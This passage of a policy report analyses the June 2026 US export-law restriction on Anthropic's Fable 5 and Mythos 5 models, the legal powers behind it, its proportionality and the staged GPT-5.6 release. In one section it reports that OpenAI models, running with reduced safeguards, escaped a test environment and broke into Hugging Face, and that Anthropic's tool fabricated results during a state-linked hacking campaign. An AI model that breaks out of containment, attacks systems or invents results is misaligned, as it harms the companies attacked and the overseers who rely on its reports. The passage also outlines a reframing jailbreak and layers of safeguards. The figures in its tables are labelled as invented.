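If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, an open model would match it between October 2026 and January 2027. A restriction imposed on the day of release could therefore delay attackers by about four to seven months, and a later one by less. The delay could also be shorter if another company released an equally capable closed model sooner or if thieves took the weights.

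The lag could be longer this time. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's results support this caution. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best open model was still far behind the leading closed models on the hardest attacks.

Open models are also cheap, which matters for attackers who want to make many attempts. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't get as far on the network, so the extra attempts would help mainly against weakly defended targets.

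The US government has so far not restricted open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House testing framework explicitly does not restrict them after release. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, such as limiting which ones American companies may host. These could reduce use by law-abiding American firms but would do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy.

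AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it withheld Mythos Preview. A restriction can lengthen this period by keeping the closed model from attackers, but the extra time is much less useful if defenders lose access too.

### What defenders lose

Woodward and Rogoyski note that the defenders who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June included businesses and government users in allied countries. Anthropic argues that which flaws a model may look for should also depend on what defenders need. If many available models can already find a flaw, Anthropic says, it is better to let Fable find it too, so that someone fixes it.

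However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If a hospital already has 200 known flaws to repair, a model that finds 50 more does little for its security this month. Officials therefore need to estimate how many repairs defenders would make with the model.

For a restriction that delays attackers by T months:

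net benefit = T × (A − D) + F − C

A is the extra attack damage per month if the model is public. D is the damage per month that defenders who lose access would have prevented with the model, so A − D is the added risk per month. F is the later damage avoided because organisations that keep access repair flaws before attackers catch up. C is the total cost to everyone else who loses access, such as programmers and researchers.

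All the figures in the two cases below are invented. In the first, a new model can attack the control software of water utilities, and no open model will match it for five months. The utilities and their suppliers keep access during the restriction. In the second, a model finds common flaws in the software of online shops. Other models do this nearly as well, an open model will match it within a month, and the government shuts off access for everyone. The middle column shows the water case with access shut off for everyone.

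| Millions of dollars, except T | Water utilities keep access | Water utilities lose access | Online shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, months of delay | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A, extra attack damage per month | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| D, damage defenders would have prevented per month | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| F, later damage avoided | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, cost to other users | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| **Net benefit** | **+170** | **+10** | **−17** |

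The restriction helps in the water case and does harm in the online-shop case, though both models might have crossed the same capability threshold. In the water case, almost all of the benefit would disappear if the utilities lost access too. The attackers and the model would be the same, so the $160 million difference comes entirely from whether the utilities can use the model.

Nobody had figures this exact in June, and probably nobody will next time. Even rough ranges would help show which assumption the decision depends on. If the result is positive for every plausible value of A but changes sign with D, officials should spend the next day calling defenders rather than running another benchmark.

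### Acting on thin evidence

The strongest objection to this kind of accounting is its poor handling of rare disasters. Suppose the online-shop model also creates a 1 in 5,000 chance each month that somebody carries out a $100 billion attack. That adds $20 million a month to A, and the net benefit rises from −$17 million to +$3 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the net benefit is −$7 million. The decision depends on which probability is right, and no existing test can distinguish them.

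A government that insists on proof of danger before restricting a model may not get it until a disaster happens. A withdrawn model can be restored, as Fable was for its customers after three weeks, but deaths from a long power cut are permanent. People who accept this argument would restrict a model on weaker evidence when the possible harm is very large and permanent.

On its own, though, the argument would justify restricting almost any capable model, because someone can always imagine a small chance of catastrophe. Restrictions also carry rare dangers. A water company that loses access to a model might miss a flaw the model would have found, and an attacker could later use that flaw to poison the supply. And if an open model already makes the same attack possible, withdrawing the closed one barely changes the odds of an attack.

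The precautionary case is therefore much stronger when officials can describe how the disaster would happen, explain why existing tools aren't enough to cause it, and preserve access for the people who could prevent it. It is also stronger before the release of open weights, because nobody can recall them. Officials can still shut off a hosted model after waiting a week for better evidence, although attackers may have gained something in that week.

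AI models have already hacked companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it wrongly believed was isolated. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service. In August Meta also said that its AI had hacked another company.

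The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that frontier models with weakened safeguards can attack real companies, not just simulated ones. But it is poor evidence about public access, because the models were running in OpenAI's own tests and a ban on selling them would not have prevented the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski regard it as a failure of containment, which calls for better isolation of test systems and firmer limits on what models may do during tests.

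An earlier case is more relevant to public access. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's commercial coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model invented some of its results, so the operators had to check its work. The group was already skilled and relied largely on freely available hacking software, so it might have managed some of the successful intrusions without the model. Only those it could not have managed without the model count towards the danger that public access added.

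## Choosing a legal power

Officials who decide that a model is too dangerous for the public need a law that lets them restrict it. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing power, so in June the Commerce Department used export law, which deals mainly with goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Fable and Mythos never left Anthropic's servers, and lawyers disagree about whether export law covers the people who used them remotely.

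### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of products with both civilian and military uses. It gives the president broad authority and has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

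BIS can put an item on a public list, and exporters then check whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. BIS can also require a licence because of who will use an item, even if the item would normally need none. An exporter might need a licence to sell a laptop to a military intelligence unit but not to a school in Shanghai.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that BIS has fairly regularly used private "is informed" letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a wider rule. The June order used the same kind of letter but applied to every foreign person worldwide.

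It applied to foreigners inside the United States because the deemed export rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't cover releases to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

The rule is hard to apply to software that calls a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee could reach Fable through a sales platform or a coding tool without logging in to Claude.

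### The legal grounds for the June order

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817, which requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section, as published on FindLaw, requires public notice and comment as part of that process. The commerce secretary then sets controls on those technologies. He may use interim controls, for example "by informing a person that a license is required for export".

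That wording helps the government, because Congress plainly expected the department to write to individual companies. But the secretary's power covers technology that has been through the identification process. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required interagency and public process, and what allowed it to act if it hadn't (Members of Congress, 2026). Commerce could reply that an interim control would be useless if officials had to wait months for public comments. The text better supports a narrower reading, in which the department can use a letter to control a technology after identifying it and before publishing a rule about it.

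Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which doesn't depend on that process. It lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

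The worldwide requirement covers people with no link to Chinese military intelligence, such as a dentist in Lisbon. The government's best justification is that a Chinese intelligence officer could also open an account in Lisbon, and Anthropic would have no way to know. Lutnick's letter of 26 June supports this explanation. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that an item ends up with someone other than the intended customer. A worldwide requirement makes some sense when a company can't identify its users, but much less for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knows by name. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

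The House members asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding, the technical tests behind it and the names of the bodies that ran them. They also asked whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. These questions matter legally as well as politically because section 744.22(b) requires a finding of risk, which must be supported by evidence.

### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

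When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the question goes to a server in the United States, which sends back text. The programmer never receives the model itself. Both of Lutnick's legal grounds apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order depended on treating this exchange as one of these.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the fullest argument that access is not an export. Users never see Fable's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release of technology, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Giving a foreign employee a copy of the weights probably would be a release, but very few of the people who lost access could have obtained a copy.

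BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

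The government's best argument is that the model's output can itself be a controlled export. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable writes a working attack for a user in Moscow, Anthropic has arguably sent that user controlled information, wherever the model's weights are stored. Similarly, an engineer in California who emailed the same instructions to Moscow could be exporting technology.

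This argument covers only some answers, since a soup recipe, for example, isn't controlled technology no matter who asks for it. Rozenshtein explains that to justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models rather than any kind of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs might help someone build. The Review also doubts that an answer nobody has yet requested can count as more than potential access.

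Commerce could also argue that access starts to resemble a transfer of the model if a rival can copy much of the model's ability by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing such access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is fairly strong for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because a company that sends a program overseas is exporting it even if the customer receives only the object code.

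Anthropic also faces a difficulty if it relies on the regulations' exemption for software that is already widely disseminated, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Fable. Anthropic can't easily claim to have disseminated the model to its users while saying that they never receive it.

On balance, the case for treating every exchange as an export is weak, but there is a respectable case for treating some answers as exports. That argument would have supported a narrower order, such as a licence requirement for foreign users who want exploit code. It also fits Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, better than Fable. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, but the government doesn't appear to have published a legal defence. The order's supporters have mostly argued that the danger was real, which doesn't establish that export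 law applied.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and federal emergency powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). On 7 July, Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported that Legion had dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. The court therefore did not rule on whether a prompt and its answer are an export.

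### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November BIS issued a rule on a related question, the remote use of advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for restricted customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

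BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice and doubts that the 2018 Act authorizes all of it. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, still hadn't become law.

The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because it concerns physical chips shipped across a border. If a data centre in Malaysia later starts serving a restricted Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. But when a user in Beijing sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, nobody has shipped anything to the user or to a foreign data centre. The rule therefore shows BIS's broader ambitions but does not settle the dispute over the June order.

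The same rule formally removed the one list entry written for the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. To restrict a model again, a government could send another private letter or write a new public entry. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category of the list, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its models against the same description, and officials would find it harder to single out one company.

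### Other American powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. The Act fits remote services better than the export regulations do, and Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act's Berman Amendment prevents the president from using these powers to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The Act would suit a ban on serving a named Chinese hacking group much better than a ban on serving everyone in countries such as Canada and Japan.

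The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others and allocate scarce supplies. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on the largest models. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption to the civilian market. Officials might make that finding about chips, but they could hardly make it about Fable, since they objected that too many people could use it. The Act is a reasonable basis for obtaining test results or giving the military priority, but a poor one for withdrawing a model because it is dangerous.

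The government can also use its power as a customer. It can stop buying a product without showing that the product endangers the public, and losing federal business can persuade a company to change its behaviour. But this doesn't stop anyone else from using the product. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

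A month later, in a separate and narrower case, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the court found that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the department's supply chain. The rulings are consistent if judges give officials wide discretion over what the military buys, but much less over penalties that affect a company's other business.

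Informal requests, like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, need no finding. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains why a leading company might agree. By cooperating, it gains influence over the rules and a place among the approved partners, and smaller rivals may struggle to catch up. A request is quick and easy to reverse, but it leaves customers with no order to challenge, and the company may agree to things that officials have no power to demand.

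A new statute would avoid most of these problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that agencies will need one to require approval for dangerous models. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher cite existing systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors that require companies to demonstrate safety before they can operate or sell. Their main practical worry is that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. The Remote Access Security Act, a much smaller change, would let BIS control remote access, but officials would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need a licence.

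| Legal route | What it permits | What the government must find | Main weakness as a way to restrict public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules, section 744.22(b) | A licence requirement for one company's exports | An unacceptable risk of military intelligence use in listed countries | Remote use may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests | A national emergency over a largely foreign threat | Exemption for informational materials |
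| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, allocation of supplies, demands for information | For civilian distribution, a scarce material essential to defence | The complaint is danger, not scarcity |
| Procurement | Refusing to buy, or excluding a supplier | Depends on the purchasing law; no finding of public danger | Private customers keep access |
| New statute | Whatever Congress authorises | Whatever Congress specifies | Congress has to pass it |

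### Free speech and due process

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the Constitution. The best-known precedent comes from the 1990s, when the United States required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they speak. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech.

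In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It held that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate procedural protections. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and discuss, and did not decide whether object code is protected. The full court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Mark and Scher therefore treat the case as persuasive at most. They explain that courts have since looked at how far software functions as a tool rather than as expression.

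Under that approach, a model's weights are probably unprotected, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Mark and Scher think training algorithms are probably protected, and so is text that people write with a model's help, because it is their speech rather than the model's. An order that shuts off a model for everyone stops people from using it to write legal briefs and political essays as well as attack code.

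The government would answer that it was restricting a dangerous tool, regardless of what its users wanted to say. A safety recall of a printing press isn't censorship, even though it stops people from printing. But officials would recall a press because it might injure the printer. They objected to Fable because of the text it might produce, which makes the restriction look more like censorship. Exploit code is also text, but it does something when a computer runs it, so a restriction limited to working attack code would be much easier to defend than one that covers every answer.

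Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the strictest test to a ban on publishing particular research, which only a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety could justify. They think a system for approving models, including those offered through an API, would probably survive as administrative licensing. The Supreme Court set out the safeguards such licensing needs in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to justify a ban. The June order applied until further notice, and Anthropic had to ask for permission. Those terms would be difficult to defend if a court decided that Fable's answers were protected speech and applied the same safeguards.

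The First Amendment also stops officials from using a valid power to punish a critic, a principle central to Judge Lin's ruling. Anthropic could have raised the same complaint about the June order. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, so retaliation would have been harder to prove than in the Pentagon case.

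The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires the federal government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a right or property. Mark and Scher see little difficulty for a system that approves models before release, provided the law specifies when a developer becomes entitled to sell. But Fable was already on sale, and customers such as Legion had contracts to use it. People have a stronger claim to notice and a hearing when the government takes away access they already have than when it refuses access in advance.

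In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue later. Officials could make a similar argument for the 12 June shutdown, since attackers might have used Fable during a hearing. That argument supports a quick shutdown but not an indefinite one. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but applying would not give the company a hearing on whether the danger was real.

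### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a law written for this purpose. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for milder measures, such as better safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them against Fable in June.

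The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may also open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The American dispute in June ended in a similar way, except that the shutdown came before the commitments.

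The Act also applies procedural rights from the EU's product safety rules. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act sooner and hear the company afterwards. By Anthropic's account, American officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Under the European procedure, the Commission would at least have had to give its reasons in writing.

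This procedure is better suited to a danger that grows over months than to a sudden one, such as a newly discovered jailbreak. A request under Article 93 also affects only the European market, so attackers elsewhere could keep using the model. The Act leaves national security to the member states, which might use their own laws if they feared misuse by a foreign intelligence service.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and can't order a developer to withdraw a model. Ministers can control transfers of technology abroad, including electronic transfers, under the Export Control Act 2002, but they would face the same dispute about whether a prompt and its answer are a transfer. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to an online service, but that law deals with illegal content and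 the protection of children, not a model's hacking capability.

If British officials found that an American model was dangerous, they would have to persuade its developer or the US government to act. They would also have no control over a US shutdown they disagreed with. In June, British organisations lost access to Fable when the US government issued an order under its export law, and the British government had no legal power to restore that access.

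## Deciding who keeps access

Officials with the legal power to restrict access still have to choose how much to restrict it and for whom. In June 2026 the US government made two different choices within two weeks. It barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers before the public.

### The measures, from mild to harsh

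The mildest measure is to strengthen a model's safeguards while everyone keeps access. It suits a danger with a known cause, such as a particular jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers check each answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system may pause while a larger model reads the conversation. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the user's other conversations, which helps OpenAI catch people who spread an attack over many innocent-looking chats. Legitimate users are sometimes delayed or refused, because defensive work can look like an attack at first. Stronger safeguards fail when somebody finds a jailbreak that the developer didn't anticipate.

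A developer can also block a class of tasks, such as writing exploits, for all users. This suits cases where the danger is limited to one skill, and it barely affects people who use the model for other work. But security teams lose a useful tool, and attackers can sometimes disguise the task as a permitted one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Amazon's technique as essentially asking Fable to read a program's code and fix any flaws. Programmers repairing software would make the same request, so reliably blocking it would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

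Identity checks require users to prove who they are before they can use the riskier functions. They suit tasks whose danger depends on who is asking. For example, a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both want the same exploit code. The checks take time, reduce users' privacy, and shut out people who lack the right documents or an employer to vouch for them. They also fail against a gang that steals a verified account or sets up a respectable-looking company.

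Giving trusted partners early access, as Project Glasswing did, suits a model that finds flaws in widely used software. Everyone else has to wait, including defenders who were overlooked. The head start is wasted if the partners fix the flaws too late, or if an attacker gains access to the model through a partner.

Officials can also ask a developer to delay a release for everyone. A delay makes sense when testers haven't finished measuring a danger or the developer hasn't finished building safeguards. It makes every user wait equally long, and it fails if nobody uses the time to test the model or fix problems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that holding back a finished model doesn't slow the development of the next one.

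Excluding users by nationality addresses the fear that a foreign government will use a model for spying or war. But it cuts off everyone abroad, including defenders in allied countries, and a foreign intelligence service can evade the ban by using an American's account.

Full withdrawal suits a severe and immediate danger that no available safeguard can contain. It is quick because a developer can switch off a hosted model without knowing anything about its users. It is also the most disruptive option, since defenders lose the model and products built on it stop working. Withdrawal fails if attackers have an equally good alternative. The research firm Gartner said the June order was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

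A measure's severity also depends on how long it lasts. A permanent identity check may exclude more people than a week's delay. Officials can combine measures too, for instance by blocking a function for everyone except verified security teams.

### Is exclusion by nationality proportionate?

Courts in Europe and elsewhere often judge whether a restriction is proportionate. They consider whether it works, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. American courts mostly use other tests, but these questions are useful for judging any restriction.

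Whether the June order could work depends on which danger officials had in mind. A foreign intelligence service that can't open its own account has to recruit an American, steal a login or set up a company in the United States. Intelligence services know how to do all of these, but each takes effort and may leave traces, so an enforced ban would have hindered them somewhat. The order made little sense as a response to the jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same technique as a foreign one.

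Officials could have taken a milder measure with Mythos 5. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, so they could have removed the ones they distrusted and let the others continue. They did something similar on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted a list of partners and, as Mayer Brown notes, their foreign employees. By then the government no longer considered nationality a sufficient reason to exclude someone. Officials might reply that they needed those two weeks to check the list.

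Fable 5 is a harder case. It returned with a retrained classifier, which was a much milder measure than a ban, and Techopedia reports that CAISI verified the classifier's success rate. But Anthropic didn't have that classifier on 12 June. It could have blocked all requests to review or repair code until the classifier was ready. Many programmers would have lost their main use of Fable, but everyone else could have kept using it.

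At most, the order delayed attackers by 18 days, and it achieved little if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things. It also cut off a model that, by Anthropic's count, the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk quoted in SC Magazine UK, contrasts the order with export controls on semiconductors, which generally set out the restrictions in advance so that companies can plan their contracts around them.

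On the public evidence, the order was disproportionate for Mythos 5. For Fable, a pause of a few days could have been proportionate if the bypass gave users Mythos-level abilities, but it should have applied to Americans too. In practice Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't enforce the ban as written.

### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the information an online service normally holds is weak evidence of nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so a location block would cut off an American in Paris and miss a French student in Boston. A credit card shows where the bank is. Even a passport might not be enough, because the deemed export rule doesn't count foreign citizens with US permanent residency as foreign nationals.

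Business accounts add another difficulty because Anthropic can identify the company but not the person typing. An engineering company, for example, may connect Fable to its own software and let 5,000 employees use it through a single account. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI. Most companies would need far longer than an evening to set up such controls.

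A rough check would have exposed Anthropic to the penalties threatened in Lutnick's letter. If a service has 100 million foreign users and a rough check recognises 99.9% of them, the remaining 100,000 keep their access, and the company may break the order each time one of them uses the model. Switching the model off for everyone was the only safe way to comply that night.

The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees presumably slowed the repair, since any who worked on Fable's safeguards could no longer use the model they were supposed to fix.

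### Allied governments and defenders

Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it within days. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access once the controls ended, but this did not happen as soon as the order was lifted. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). He said the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, in the meantime.

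Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no warning of the order and no contractual remedy. They expect this exposure to matter more as models improve, although most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A University of Surrey summary of their paper recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with the US government rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would have been little help in June, since the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised customers.

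At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that such partners should be included in the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. Chatham House warns that a scheme limited to some countries will increase fears of a gap in cyber defence between those with access and those without.

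Foreign testing bodies can lose access too. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although similar American organisations tested it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article, so outsiders couldn't tell whether US officials were involved. British officials saw the decision as a sign of a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

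Excluding foreign institutes also disadvantages the United States, because UK AISI might notice a danger that American testers miss. Chatham House argues that exclusion weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis that AI caused or made worse.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

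A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model the day before with Lutnick, who wanted confirmation that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's blunter account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval.

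OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that roughly 20 customers had been approved and that OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that during the selection it shared names and the government gave feedback. Some of the customers could also use versions with looser safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

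OpenAI said in its announcement that it was acting at the government's request, but it objected to the arrangement. It didn't believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to release the model widely within weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

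GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in its series, was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cyber skills. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI accepted that such tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. Officials may have had a lower threshold or doubted the tests. Because the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 didn't yet exist, OpenAI had no official standard to meet.

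The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on Thursday, 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI immediately began expanding the preview worldwide.

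Axios' source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). The official was right that Executive Order 14409 creates no duty to obtain permission, but the June order had given OpenAI good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

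The preview was fairly mild compared with the June order, because nobody lost a product they already relied on and the wait was short. Its benefit is hard to judge, because Axios' source mentioned more tests and meetings but no particular weakness that OpenAI had to fix. David Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but he generally opposed holding back American models. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

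### Who chooses the partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models first (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of a similar programme, Daybreak.

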